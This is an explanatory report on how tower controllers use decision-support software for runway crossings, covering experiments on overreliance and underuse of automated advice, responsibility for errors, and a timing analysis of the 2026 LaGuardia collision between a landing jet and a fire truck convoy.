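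The software can calculate whether the controller has enough time to check a suggestion. Suppose a truck takes 15 seconds to start moving and clear the runway, and the tower wants 20 seconds to spare before a jet arrives. The driver must have the clearance at least 35 seconds before the jet reaches the crossing point. If the controller takes 3 seconds to notice a suggestion, 5 to check it and 4 to speak, the suggestion must appear at least 47 seconds before the jet arrives. If it would appear with only 45 seconds left, the controller could meet the deadline only by cutting the check short. The software should withhold the suggestion in that case, because showing it would encourage the controller to approve it without checking.

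To check the software's result, the controller needs some information that the software didn't supply. If a fire truck has no transmitter and the radar has lost it, the truck will be missing from both the software's calculation and the map the controller uses to check it, so the two will agree even though both are wrong. The controller can get independent evidence by looking out of the window or asking the driver.

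Controllers also need to be able to refuse a suggestion in practice. A controller can nearly always hold a maintenance truck, but this is much harder if the software has planned the next ten minutes of traffic around that crossing. The software can make refusing easier by showing the second-best option and how much delay it would cause. Supervisors can also weaken a controller's authority if they ask for an explanation of every rejected suggestion but never of an accepted one, because controllers will soon learn that accepting causes less trouble.

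A decision made entirely by a person can fail the same test, because keeping software out of it doesn't give the controller more time. At LaGuardia, the controller had the authority to refuse the crossing and an easy alternative, holding the fire trucks. But the controller was busy on two frequencies, and the jet was only seconds from landing.

The controller using a system also can't judge whether it is working well overall. Gaube and colleagues recommend that other people also study the records over days or weeks. In a tower, they could look at how often controllers reject suggestions and how long they take to accept them. If controllers reject nothing for a month, the software may be excellent or they may not be checking its suggestions, and the acceptance times would help show which.

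### Should every clearance stay human?

A good reason to leave clearances to controllers is that they have information the software lacks. Veyrié and colleagues give examples of controllers who delay an instruction to keep their options open, or who are waiting for a pilot's readback or an answer from a neighbouring sector. A tower controller may have noticed that a driver sounds unsure of the way.

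Another reason to leave a task with controllers is to keep them in practice. The National Research Council panel expected people to lose skills when software does the work for them, and then to react more slowly in an emergency. It recommended that recovery from a failure never depend on a skill likely to fade. If software granted most crossings, controllers would get little practice at judging gaps between arrivals, a skill they would need as soon as the software stopped.

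One argument for more automation is that controllers forget clearances and misjudge gaps too, and that many places don't have enough of them. Nöhren and colleagues cite the shortage as a reason for their project. To guard against most of these mistakes, software needs the power to refuse a crossing but not to grant one. If a controller enters a crossing clearance that conflicts with a landing, software could keep the lights red and sound an alarm. If the software is wrong, the truck waits. Limiting software in this way would preserve most of the safety benefit, although it wouldn't reduce the number of controllers a tower needs.

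The case for automatic action is much stronger when only seconds remain, because many runway conflicts develop faster than a controller can relay a warning. People under stress also tend to trade accuracy for speed when they have to think of a response themselves. The National Research Council panel saw this as an argument for TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in the cockpit.

In the mid-1990s, pilots ignored 30 to 50 percent of TCAS instructions or followed them incorrectly. Those who did respond changed height by about 600 feet instead of the recommended 300, which could take them into another aircraft's level. The manoeuvres surprised controllers, who then had to rebuild their picture of the traffic. The system's calculations also depend on both aircraft complying, so the situation can get worse if only one does. Drivers and pilots would need similar training for automatic instructions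 on a runway, and the controller should see each instruction at the same moment they do.

Another objection is that stopping may be the wrong action. In the earlier example, the truck needed 40 metres to stop, and the edge of the runway was 60 metres past the hold-short line. A stop order works only if it comes within 2 seconds of the truck crossing the line, before the truck is more than 20 metres past it. A later order would leave the truck on the runway. A driver already on the runway should usually keep going and get off it.

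This narrows the case for automatic action but doesn't defeat it. Red lights at the line are justified because they work before the driver has committed to crossing. An automatic voice that told every truck in a conflict to stop would be dangerous, and software that chose between "stop" and "keep going" would depend on the speed estimates that failed for the closely bunched trucks described earlier. Until tracking is reliable enough, the controller and the driver should make that choice, even though they may be too slow.

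### Who answers for a mistake?

When a controller gives a clearance unaided, responsibility is fairly clear. The controller answers for the decision, and the employer answers for the staffing, training and equipment behind it. Automation makes responsibility less clear. The National Research Council panel found that even TCAS, which only gives advice, had left it unclear who was responsible for errors.

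Under the Delft design, the controller is still ultimately responsible for every flight in the area, including those the software directs, and can take back any of them at any time. But when six controllers tried an early version, they seemed to pay less attention to the flights they had delegated. If one of those flights got into trouble, the controller would be responsible for an aircraft that the system had encouraged them to watch less closely. Gaube and colleagues warn about arrangements like this, which give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it.

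Never holding controllers responsible for the software's suggestions would be no better, because it would remove a reason to check them. A fairer rule would tie responsibility to the four conditions. Controllers would be responsible for accepting a bad suggestion if they had the time and information to recognise it and a real chance to refuse it. If the suggestion came too late to check, the organisation that set the timing would be responsible. That organisation would also be responsible for automatic actions such as red lights, and the manufacturer would be responsible if the software did not work as specified.

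Investigators could apply this rule only if the system recorded what the controller's screen showed, how many seconds the controller had, and which alternatives were available. The CODA design already includes a log of which score triggered each change of mode. A tower system would also need to record suggestions that the controller rejected or never saw, because a log of only the accepted ones would make the software look better than it was.

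## How well do controllers use advice that is usually right?

Recognising a bad suggestion gets harder as the software improves, because controllers may work for weeks without seeing one.

*Trustworthy AI* (2025), a field study of British air traffic control, found that the tools controllers already use are not completely dependable, but the work is safe because controllers know when to trust each tool and how to work around it when they can't. The study concludes that AI tools don't have to be perfect either, as long as controllers can recognise their limits. But people learn a tool's limits mostly by seeing it fail, and a runway system that fails once in several years gives them little chance to learn.

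### Four separate problems

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, or not looking for a problem because the software hasn't mentioned one. Underuse means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. (Researchers often call these misuse and disuse, as in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*.) Controllers can also lose awareness of the traffic, or lose the skill to manage it without help. The four problems have different causes:

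| Problem | Usual cause | Example with the maintenance truck |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | The software has nearly always been right, or the controller is too busy to check | The controller approves a suggested crossing without looking for the jet |
| Underuse | Too many needless alerts, or advice that doesn't fit the controller's plan | The controller dismisses a correct warning about the truck |
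| Loss of awareness | The software does the searching and comparing | The software fails, and the controller doesn't know where the truck is |
| Loss of skill | Months with little practice | The controller knows where everything is but misjudges the gap |

Distrust, loss of awareness and loss of skill can occur separately. The Haneda controllers underused their runway monitor because they distrusted it. A controller who distrusts an aid can still lose awareness if the aid does the searching. Awareness can fade within minutes, but a controller can rebuild it quickly by studying the traffic. Skill fades much more slowly and takes longer to recover.

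Controllers can perform well even when automation makes them less aware of the traffic. In *Decision support automation research in the en route air traffic control environment* (2002), Willems and Heiney tested 16 certified American controllers with different amounts of automation. More automation lowered their awareness of the traffic, and the assisting controllers looked more at the tool and less at the radar. But where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated it better with more automation. The loss of awareness may harm performance only when the tool fails.

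### What overreliance costs

Suppose a controller and a warning system each miss 5 percent of conflicts, and their misses are independent. (These figures are only an illustration.) Both miss the same conflict in

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent of cases.

Now suppose the controller starts to rely on the system and, when it is silent, misses half of the conflicts. Together they miss

0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5 percent.

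Out of 1,000 conflicts, the system misses 50. A controller who keeps looking for conflicts misses two or three of those 50, while one who relies on the system misses 25, about ten times as many.

Even so, the controller misses fewer with the system than the 50 they would miss working alone. This improvement makes overreliance hard to detect from safety records. Staff at a tower would see misses fall by half after the system was installed and might not realise they could have fallen by 95 percent.

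The calculation also assumes that the controller acts on every correct warning. If the same controller dismisses 3 percent of correct warnings as needless, that adds 0.95 × 0.03, or 2.85 percent, bringing the total to 5.35 percent, slightly worse than having no system. Dismissing even a small share of correct warnings can do as much harm as heavy overreliance, because the system warns correctly of 95 percent of conflicts and misses only 5 percent.

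### Experiments with imperfect aids

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced controllers in a simulation where pilots shared some of the responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. When an aid reliably warned the controllers of conflicts between aircraft, they performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

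Later experiments have varied how much of the work an aid does. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that when software does more, people do better in routine work but cope worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) partly confirmed it in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a study of 204 students who directed simulated aircraft for three half-hour sessions. For half of the students, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same height, and the student had to decide whether the two aircraft would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts by itself. Both aids handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly.

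The students whose software resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to deal with the conflicts it missed. An airliner on final approach covers about 850 metres in that time. They caught about as many of these conflicts as the other group, so their main problem was delay. Loss of awareness would explain the delay, although Griffiths and colleagues did not measure awareness.

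These results suggest that software should only highlight problems and leave the rest to people. But Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, found that highlighting has its own danger. They gave 192 people a highlighting aid, an aid that resolved conflicts, or both, and made the automation fail once:

| Aid | What failed | Compared with a resolving aid that failed on its own |
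|---|---|---|
| Both | Only the resolving | Miss rate 8 percentage points lower; failure detected 23.6 seconds sooner |
| Both | Both | Miss rate 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | Miss rate 42 points higher |

Bowden and colleagues think participants relied too much on the highlighting to tell them where to look. The students in the other experiment may have been more careful because they saw six failures and learned to check aircraft that weren't highlighted. If so, tower controllers are more like the participants who saw only one failure. A tower display that highlights occupied runways or conflicts could therefore make controllers less likely to notice a truck that the software has missed.

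The evidence on trust is less consistent. In 2022, Griffiths and colleagues found that people who trusted the automation more than usual were slower to deal with its failures. In the 2025 experiment, across both aids, students were more likely to catch a conflict the aid had missed when their trust was above their own average, perhaps because they had learned to predict the aid's behaviour. Workload made no difference in 2022, but in 2025 each extra point of workload on a ten-point scale made students 1.75 times less likely to catch a missed conflict. This would be a serious problem in a tower, because controllers need an aid most when they are busy.

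### When the tool recommends a route

In *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) studied how people at the FAA's technical center used a tool that recommends routes. Sixteen staff members with no experience of traffic flow management had four minutes to reroute five flights around bad weather. They scored points for avoiding storms, congestion and delay, and also had to monitor traffic levels and answer messages.

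In most sessions, a tool recommended one or three of the six available routes. When the tool was reliable and recommended a single route, that route was the best for four of the five flights. When it was unreliable, it never recommended the best route. Participants could look up the other routes, but each lookup took three seconds.

Participants scored higher with the reliable tool. With the unreliable one, they did almost as well if their other tasks left them time to check the alternatives, but scored lowest if they were busy. Showing three recommendations instead of one didn't improve scores when the tool was unreliable, and lowered them slightly when it was reliable.

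Half of the participants also saw three extra slides explaining which version of the tool worked well for which direction of flight. These participants did better than the others when workload was high, but not when it was low. From the slides, they quickly learned the sort of thing that the British controllers had learned through experience. Controllers using a runway tool might similarly be taught that its suggestions are less dependable when vehicles without transmitters are nearby.

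When the unreliable tool recommended only one route, that route was the second or third best of the six. Participants who accepted it lost a few points, which is far less serious than the collision a controller could cause by accepting a bad crossing.

### From the simulator to the tower

Conflicts are far more common in these simulations than at a real airport. The students faced a conflict every three minutes on average and an automation failure every 15 minutes. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, an experiment on high-altitude traffic, each phase lasted eight minutes and participants could face up to three conflicts at once. At the imaginary airport with one real conflict a year, a system that missed 5 percent of conflicts would miss one every 20 years. Experiments probably underestimate how much people relax when nothing has gone wrong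 for that long.

Small groups are another limitation. If 16 controllers each met one failure and all caught it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 17 percent, because at that rate a group of 16 would have a 5 percent chance of missing none. Students are easier to recruit in large numbers, but they lack a controller's habits and expertise, and Griffiths and colleagues say tests with experts are needed.

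The tasks also differ. *Flexible Air Traffic Controller Deployment with Artificial Intelligence Based Decision Support* reviewed 52 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that much of the research was about high-altitude traffic and none was directly about towers. Tower controllers can check a suggestion by looking out of the window, which may protect them from some errors, but they usually have less time to do so. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, most research on what makes people depend on an aid has used aids that diagnose a problem rather than recommend an action.

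Most of these experiments tested people working alone. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) examines controllers' trust in their colleagues and institution as well as in their tools. A new controller might accept a tool's advice because everyone else in the tower does, and that influence would not show up in an experiment on one person alone.

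### Matching the controller's own strategy

If controllers reject good advice because they would have solved the problem differently, software could imitate their methods. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes how Hilburn, Westin and Borst tested this idea with 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland. In the first week, the controllers resolved conflicts by hand. Each conflict came up four times, with the map rotated and the waypoints renamed so that the controllers wouldn't recognise it.

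In the fourth week, the controllers handled the same conflicts with what they believed was automated advice. Half of the suggestions were their own earlier solutions, and half were a colleague's, which were different but also safe. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one.

The controllers accepted 75.0 percent of their own solutions and 56.6 percent of their colleagues'. They responded to their own in 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.9 seconds for their colleagues'. None of them reported recognising their own solutions.

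One explanation for why controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions is that they were biased against machines. In a follow-up with five experienced controllers, the researchers presented the advice as coming from either a person or software. The controllers slightly preferred the human adviser in questionnaires, but the stated source made no difference to how they responded in the simulation.

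Inconsistency is a more likely explanation. Westin compared how controllers had solved the same conflict each time and found that they were consistent about the general approach, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of or behind the other, but not about details such as which way to turn it and by how much. A controller may therefore have rejected an old solution because another one seemed better that day.

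Matching seems to reduce underuse, but the experiment can't show whether it affects overreliance, because all the advice was safe. Matching could make overreliance worse, since a bad suggestion in a familiar style might be harder to notice. Westin acknowledges that matching can increase acceptance and trust regardless of how well the system performs, and suggests matching may be most useful when a tool is new.

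The controllers also accepted 74.6 percent of suggestions in complex traffic but 57.0 percent in simple traffic, a difference about as large as the effect of matching. Some said they felt driven by the display and cut short their own assessment when busy. High acceptance rates, including any for the FAA's AI routing adviser, may therefore partly reflect time pressure.

Matching the software's advice to individual controllers would be awkward in a tower because controllers work as a team and take over from one another. If the software suggested runway crossings in a different style for each local controller, the ground controller would find them harder to anticipate. Matching the advice to the tower's shared procedures makes more sense.

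Another approach is to show controllers every safe option and let them choose. Klomp (2023), in *Solution Space Concept for Trajectory-Based Air Traffic Control*, tested a display that marks safe and unsafe changes to an aircraft's path. Experts typically made a plan first and used the display to check it. Novices often let the display guide them and chose paths close to the edge of the unsafe area. When Klomp repeated the experiment with larger safety margins marked on the display, novices left as much room as the experts had in the first experiment. A crossing tool could similarly leave out gaps that are barely long enough.

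### Showing reasons

An explanation should help controllers reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. Studies often measure other outcomes, such as whether people understand or trust the system. Meier and colleagues report that showing more of a system's reasoning can increase trust and awareness, but can also increase mental load and lead to complacency.

Westin tested two displays with nine trainee controllers. The trainees understood the more informative display better, but it did not change how much they favoured advice that matched their own solutions. Cartocci (2026) tested visual explanations on controllers while recording their brain activity. Less experienced controllers thought the AI had more effect on their work than experts did. This is useful for deciding whom to train, but controllers' impressions don't show whether the explanations improved their decisions.

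The most useful reasons for the software's advice are probably those a controller can check. "Best available crossing" gives the controller nothing to compare with the runway. "Three vehicles, clear of the runway 25 seconds before the next arrival" is much better, because a controller who knows that seven fire trucks are coming can see that the software has lost track of four. This message also takes only a second or two to read, whereas a full account of the calculation could use up the time available for looking outside.

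### Showing confidence

Software can also show how likely its advice is to be right. Woroch and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which people made better use of alerts labelled "possible", "likely" or "urgent". They also cite a 2002 experiment in which people were told what percentage of the time the automation was right. Some participants who knew it was right 80 percent of the time agreed with it about 80 percent of the time.

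This sounds sensible, but it lowers their accuracy. Suppose there are two possible answers each time. Someone who always follows the software is right 80 percent of the time. Someone who follows it 80 percent of the time, without knowing which answers are wrong, is right in

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, or 68 percent of cases.

A confidence label on each suggestion would be more useful to a controller than an average over all cases, because it would show which suggestions to check, provided that the labels are accurate. If the software labels a crossing "likely safe", tower controllers should know from past records how often crossings with that label were safe. Evidence that these labels help is limited, and *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, on conflict alerts for pilots, calls for more research on them.

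Confidence displays can flag a doubtful track or an uncertain speed, but software that has completely missed a truck on the runway may still report high confidence that the runway is free.

### Deciding before the advice appears

If controllers choose a crossing before they see the software's suggestion, they have to look at the traffic themselves. In the earlier calculation, this could bring their miss rate when the software is silent back towards 5 percent. Klomp's experts did roughly this, out of habit, when they used the display to check a plan. The experiment did not compare this with seeing the display's options first, so it is only indirect evidence.

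The main drawback is the added time. In the earlier example, a crossing suggestion had to appear at least 47 seconds before the jet reached the crossing point. If the controller first spent 5 seconds choosing a crossing, the process would have to start at least 52 seconds before the jet got there. Controllers might also get attached to their first choice and reject a better suggestion, so they would underuse the advice instead of relying on it too much. And if they had to choose first for every routine crossing, they would probably start entering the first answer that came to mind.

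Software that checks clearances for conflicts avoids most of these drawbacks because it responds only after the controller has decided. This keeps the controller's judgement independent and adds no extra step in towers where controllers already enter clearances electronically. It doesn't help a controller who can't find a good crossing, so it suits routine work better than an unusual emergency.

### Practice without the aid

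None of these experiments lasted long enough to test practice, the obvious remedy for loss of skill. The students used the automation for 90 minutes, while a controller might use it for years. How much practice a controller needs, and how often, is still unknown.

A tower could switch off route suggestions during quiet periods so that controllers keep judging the gaps between arrivals themselves. It should leave the collision warnings on, because controllers can practise planning with them on. This practice would maintain ordinary skills, but it wouldn't prepare controllers for bad advice from the software during a busy period.

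Controllers can use a simulator to practise noticing conflicts that the software misses. Instructors could hide a truck from the software during an otherwise routine session, without warning the controller, and measure how long the controller takes to notice it. With two such exercises a year, each controller would experience 40 missed conflicts in 20 years, compared with one for the whole tower in real traffic.

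## How can rescue vehicles be routed across a working runway?

Airport fire crews have only a few minutes to reach an aircraft in trouble, and the quickest route may cross a runway in use. Their vehicles travel in groups, which take longer to cross than one maintenance truck. The controller therefore has to find a longer gap in the traffic while under more pressure to hurry.

### How fast the vehicles have to arrive

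The eCFR's *Aircraft rescue and firefighting*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, sets time limits that an airport must meet in a test when the FAA asks for one. Within three minutes of the alarm, at least one fire vehicle must drive from its post to the midpoint of the farthest runway that airlines use, or to a point about as far away, and start applying foam or another extinguishing agent. The other required vehicles must do the same within four minutes.

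European airports have a three-minute limit and a two-minute target for the response time of rescue vehicles. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, says in *FAQ n.140168* (2024) that airports should meet the limit when visibility and surface conditions are good, and get as close to the target as reasonably possible, for example by improving access roads or the location of fire stations. The Flight Safety Foundation (1995) quoted the same two figures from ICAO's international standard.

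The US test includes no extra time for waiting at a runway. At 30 miles an hour, a truck covers about 2.4 kilometres in three minutes, and a 25-second wait reduces that by 335 metres.

Emergency vehicles have priority on roads but must always give way to aircraft on the airfield. The FAA alert *Public Safety Personnel Operating in the Movement Area* reminded drivers of this after nine public safety vehicles had entered runways or taxiways without permission in 62 days. According to ICAO's rescue and firefighting manual, fire vehicles come under the direction of air traffic control as soon as they enter the movement area, so the controller has to decide how long they wait.

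### The collision at LaGuardia

On the night of 22 March 2026, a United flight at LaGuardia rejected two take-offs and then declared an emergency because an odour was making flight attendants ill, according to CNN's *Firefighter heard ‘stop stop stop’ before deadly LaGuardia collision*. Four fire trucks, a tool truck, a truck carrying stairs and a police vehicle set out to help, all without transponders. Their route along taxiway D crossed runway 4, where the local controller had just cleared an Air Canada Express jet, Jazz flight 646, to land.

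The NTSB gives these times and distances in its preliminary report:

| Time | Jet's distance from taxiway D | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23:35:28 | 4.6 nautical miles | The vehicles leave the fire station area |
| 23:35:47 | 3.7 nautical miles | Another transmission blocks the tool truck's call; the previous arrival passes taxiway D |
| 23:36:21 | 2.3 nautical miles | The tool truck calls again |
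| 23:36:44 | 1.5 nautical miles | The controller asks which vehicle needs to cross |
| 23:36:51 | 1.2 nautical miles | The red entrance lights come on at taxiway D |
| 23:37:04 | 4,400 feet | The controller tells "Truck 1 and company" to cross |
| 23:37:07 | 3,700 feet | Truck 1 reads this back and starts moving |
| 23:37:12 | 2,550 feet | The controller instructs another airplane, then tells Truck 1 to stop |
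| 23:37:17 | 1,450 feet | The jet's main wheels touch down; Truck 1 has passed the hold-short line |
| 23:37:20 | – | The controller tells Truck 1 to stop again |
| 23:37:22 | 400 feet | Truck 1 enters the runway at 30 miles an hour |
| About 23:37:24 | 0 | The jet hits Truck 1 |

The convoy changed its leader while it waited. The tool truck was supposed to lead, but after its second call its crew arranged for Truck 1 to talk to the tower, and Truck 1 moved to the front. Truck 1's crew took 12 seconds to answer the controller's question. The tool truck's second call may also have been blocked. WPDH's *NTSB Begins Investigation Into LaGuardia Crash Involving Firetruck* (2026) reports that an investigator at a March briefing described a call that was blocked 63 seconds before the cockpit recording ended. That timing matches the second call, not the first.

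The local controller was handling both frequencies while the ground controller was busy. The NTSB found that two controllers were scheduled for that shift and two were on duty. But in August, ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026) reported allegations that two other controllers had gone home about an hour early. Nobody has established whether their presence would have changed the outcome.

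The FAA has since barred towers from combining the local and ground positions while they use "line up and wait", a procedure in which an aircraft waits on the runway for its take-off clearance. The rule took effect on 24 November, according to IBTimes UK's *New FAA 'Line Up and Wait' Rule Hits Thanksgiving*. A tower that isn't using the procedure can still put one controller on both frequencies.

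The cause of the collision is still undetermined. The NTSB's case page, *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026), dates from 23 April, the same day as the preliminary report. ABC News said in August that the final report was 12 to 24 months away, and the investigation was still open in mid-October, according to AVweb's *Business Jet Takes Off Without Clearance At LaGuardia*.

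### What each safeguard could have done

The red entrance lights were the best chance to prevent the collision. They came on 13 seconds before the clearance, when Truck 1 was standing about 300 feet short of the hold-short line, where the lights begin. They stayed on until the truck had almost reached the runway. If the truck had stopped for them, the jet would have missed it. The NTSB has not said why the crew drove past them.

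The surveillance display showed only two targets for the seven waiting vehicles, so it couldn't remind the controller how many there were. The safety logic couldn't track the trucks and gave no alert.

Even if the trucks had carried transponders, an alarm might have come too late. If the software had predicted the conflict the moment Truck 1 moved, at 23:37:07, the controller would still have needed time to notice the alarm, decide and speak. Allowing 12 seconds for this, as in the earlier example, puts the order to stop at 23:37:19, later than the controller's actual first order. An alarm triggered by crossing the hold-short line would have come later still. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said more work was needed to determine whether an alert could have prevented the crash, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

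Transponders could have helped more before the clearance, by showing the controller seven named vehicles waiting to cross. In May 2025, the FAA urged airports with systems like LaGuardia's to fit them. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs LaGuardia, announced in April 2026 that it would put them on its fire trucks and other rescue vehicles, according to Fortune (2026). Software that compared clearances could have raised an alarm at 23:37:04, before the truck moved, but only if the controller had entered both clearances into it.

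The controller's first order to stop came early enough to keep the truck off the runway, but the second came too late. According to the briefing that WPDH summarises, the controller gave the first order 9 seconds before the recording ended, at about 23:37:15. If the driver had taken 2 seconds to react and then braked as in the earlier examples, the truck would have passed the hold-short line but stopped short of the runway. At the second order, the truck was just over 100 feet from the runway and moving at 29 miles an hour, or about 43 feet a second. It would have covered 85 feet in the 2 seconds before the driver braked, and would have stopped on the runway.

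The firefighter who operated Truck 1's water turret remembered hearing "stop stop stop" but not knowing who it was for. The controller had just told a Frontier Airlines plane to hold its position, so a listener could easily have thought the call was for that crew. The firefighter realised the order was for his truck only when he heard the call sign. Saying "Truck 1, stop" takes about half a second longer than "stop" but could have saved several seconds.

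The fire crews could also have spotted the jet themselves. The FAA's *Airfield Procedures for Vehicles Pedestrians* (2026) tells drivers to look twice before crossing a runway and to listen to the controller's instructions to others. The tool truck's driver saw the jet shortly after hearing the crossing clearance and called "stop stop stop" on the radio, so the jet was visible from at least one vehicle in the convoy. Listening might not have helped, because the controller had cleared the jet to land 21 seconds before the vehicles left the station area.

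The cockpit voice recorder captured the crossing clearance, so the pilots' radio received it too. The jet was then about 130 feet above the ground. If the pilots had understood the danger at once, taken 3 seconds to respond and needed another 5 to stop the descent, they would have levelled off at about 23:37:12. In its actual descent, the jet was 30 feet up at that time. The NTSB has not said whether the pilots noticed the clearance.

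### Was there ever time to cross?

The following calculation is an illustration, not a finding of the investigation. It uses the reported times and distances, but assumed values for runway size, truck size and convoy spacing.

When the controller gave the clearance, the jet was 4,400 feet from the crossing point and flying at about 133 knots, or 224 feet a second. At that speed it would arrive in

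4,400 / 224 = 19.6 seconds.

Truck 1 started moving after 3 seconds and took about 15 more to reach the edge of the runway. If the runway is 150 feet wide and the truck is 40 feet long, driving across at 44 feet a second takes another 4.3 seconds. Truck 1 would therefore have cleared the runway after about 22 seconds, more than 2 seconds too late. Six more vehicles were behind it.

For a whole convoy, the time from the clearance until the last vehicle is off the runway is

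*T* = *r* + *a* + (*w* + *l*) / *v* + (*n* − 1) × *h*

Here *r* is the delay before the leader moves, *a* is its driving time to the runway, *w* is the runway's width, *l* is the length of a vehicle, *v* is the speed, *n* is the number of vehicles and *h* is the time interval between vehicles. With an interval of 3 seconds, seven vehicles need about 40 seconds (3 + 15 + 4.3 + 18).

They also have to finish crossing by the time the jet passes the landing threshold, well before it reaches the crossing point, according to the FAA's *Chapter 3. Airport Traffic Control*. The version in force that night had the same requirement, after the FAA's *Taxi and Ground Movement Operations* (2025) amended it in August 2025. The jet passed the threshold at 23:37:11, which gave the convoy 7 seconds for a crossing that needed 40.

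The convoy would have needed its clearance much earlier. With a safety margin of 10 seconds, the latest times would have been:

| Vehicles | Time needed to cross | Latest clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 seconds | 23:36:39 |
| 3 | 28 seconds | 23:36:33 |
| 7 | 40 seconds | 23:36:21 |

The previous arrival passed taxiway D at about 23:35:47, so the controller could have cleared all seven vehicles at any time in the next 34 seconds. The tool truck's blocked call came at the start of that period and its second call at the end. By the time the controller asked who needed to cross, at 23:36:44, it was too late for even one truck to cross. If the first call had not been blocked, the convoy might have crossed safely.

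This is uncertain because the vehicles may not have been ready. Truck 1 was just turning onto the taxiway to the meeting point when the tool truck first called. Heavy trucks starting from rest may also spread out more. With 5 seconds between vehicles instead of 3, the crossing would take 52 seconds and the latest clearance would be at 23:36:09.

The safety margin has to cover several errors at once. Suppose the jet could arrive 2 seconds early, the leader could start 3 seconds late, and the convoy could take 5 seconds longer than planned to pass. These add up to 10 seconds. A statistician might combine them as independent errors, which gives

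√(2² + 3² + 5²) = 6.2 seconds.

Treating the errors as independent would be too optimistic for a runway, because they can share a cause. For example, a convoy that is unsure who is leading will probably both start late and spread out.

The convoy could also have saved time by waiting at the hold-short line instead of 300 feet behind it. The lead vehicle would have cleared the runway about 7 seconds sooner, assuming the same acceleration. The entrance lights would also have been directly in front of its driver.

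### How a route planner would handle the crossing

A route planner represents the airfield as a graph, a network of points joined by segments. The points are places such as the fire station, taxiway junctions and hold-short lines, and the segments are the taxiways and roads between them. Each segment has a numerical weight, and the planner searches for the route with the lowest total weight.

A European research project called ASTAIR is developing a planner of this kind for taxiing aircraft. The cost of a taxiway segment in the version described by von der Burg and Sharpanskykh, in *Exploring Human-Automation Interactions in Next-Generation Airport Surface Movement Operations*, is

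cost = (*t* + 0.1 × *d*) × *k*

where *t* is the taxi time in seconds, *d* is the distance in metres and *k* is a factor that discourages aircraft from using a taxiway in the wrong direction. A 500-metre segment that takes 50 seconds costs 100 in the usual direction, where *k* is 1. If *k* is 1.2 in the other direction, it costs 120.

Von der Burg and Sharpanskykh tested different values of *k* on two days of traffic at Amsterdam Schiphol airport. With *k* above 1.2, the simulated aircraft kept to the usual directions more often than the real aircraft had, but taxi times rose slightly. A planner for fire trucks could set *k* to 1 everywhere to find the fastest route. But controllers find unusual routes harder to follow in heavy traffic, and they may have to take over if the software fails. A fire truck should therefore probably leave the usual pattern only when this saves a worthwhile amount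 of time.

Planning a runway crossing also requires time windows, the periods when the whole convoy can cross. In the LaGuardia example, the window for giving the clearance ran from 23:35:47 to 23:36:21. The next one would have opened at about 23:37:24, when the jet had passed taxiway D.

The planner starts at the fire station and works outwards, recording the earliest time the convoy could reach each point. At a runway, it adds the wait until the next window long enough for the convoy to cross. It continues until it has the earliest arrival time at the aircraft in distress. This method works because the convoy can always wait, so reaching one point sooner never delays its arrival at the next.

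Suppose the convoy can reach the aircraft in 95 seconds by crossing the runway without waiting, or in 150 seconds by a road around the end of the runway. The planner would choose the crossing unless the convoy had to wait more than 55 seconds.

The planner must also reserve space for the convoy on the taxiways. If there are 3 seconds between vehicles, the seventh passes a junction 18 seconds after the first, and no aircraft should enter the junction during that time. ASTAIR resolves conflicts like this by giving each aircraft a priority and adjusting the routes or speeds of those with lower priority. Controllers can change the priority of one vehicle or a whole group.

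Giving a rescue vehicle priority does little to get it across a runway, because an aircraft on final approach can't stop and wait. Priority doesn't always help on taxiways either. In one of von der Burg and Sharpanskykh's examples, an aircraft taxiing to the runway declares an emergency and has to return to its stand. Raising its priority had no significant effect on its own route or on other aircraft, perhaps because the planner had already found good routes for all of them.

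The planner has to recalculate when an arrival changes. If a jet will reach the threshold 8 seconds early, the window for the clearance closes 8 seconds sooner. The planner can withdraw its proposal if the controller hasn't yet given the clearance. Once the convoy is cleared and moving, the controller has to choose quickly whether to stop it at the line or send the jet around, so the software should raise an alarm instead of silently drawing a new route.

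A controller couldn't rely on a crossing window that opened and closed on the display as the estimated arrival time varied by a second or two. To avoid this, the planner could require a few seconds more than the minimum margin before it first offers a crossing, and withdraw the offer only if the margin falls below the minimum.

### Hold the convoy, send the arrival around, or avoid the runway?

Holding the convoy at 23:37:04 would have delayed it by about 25 seconds, with 20 for the jet to pass and a few more for a new clearance. That delay would have mattered little for an odour on an aircraft near a terminal. Even for a fire, the harm from such a delay would usually be small compared with the risk of a collision that injures the rescuers and creates a second emergency. At LaGuardia, the other vehicles had to abandon the original call and help at the collision.

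The wait depends on the spacing of arrivals. In the LaGuardia example, the jet needed about 13 seconds to get from the threshold to the crossing point, and the convoy needed its clearance at least 50 seconds before the jet reached the threshold. Each arrival therefore rules out a clearance for 63 seconds, or 45 seconds if only one truck is crossing:

| Time between arrivals | Time available to clear one truck | Time available to clear seven vehicles |
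|---|---|---|
| 180 seconds | 135 seconds | 117 seconds |
| 97 seconds, as at LaGuardia | 52 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 15 seconds | None |
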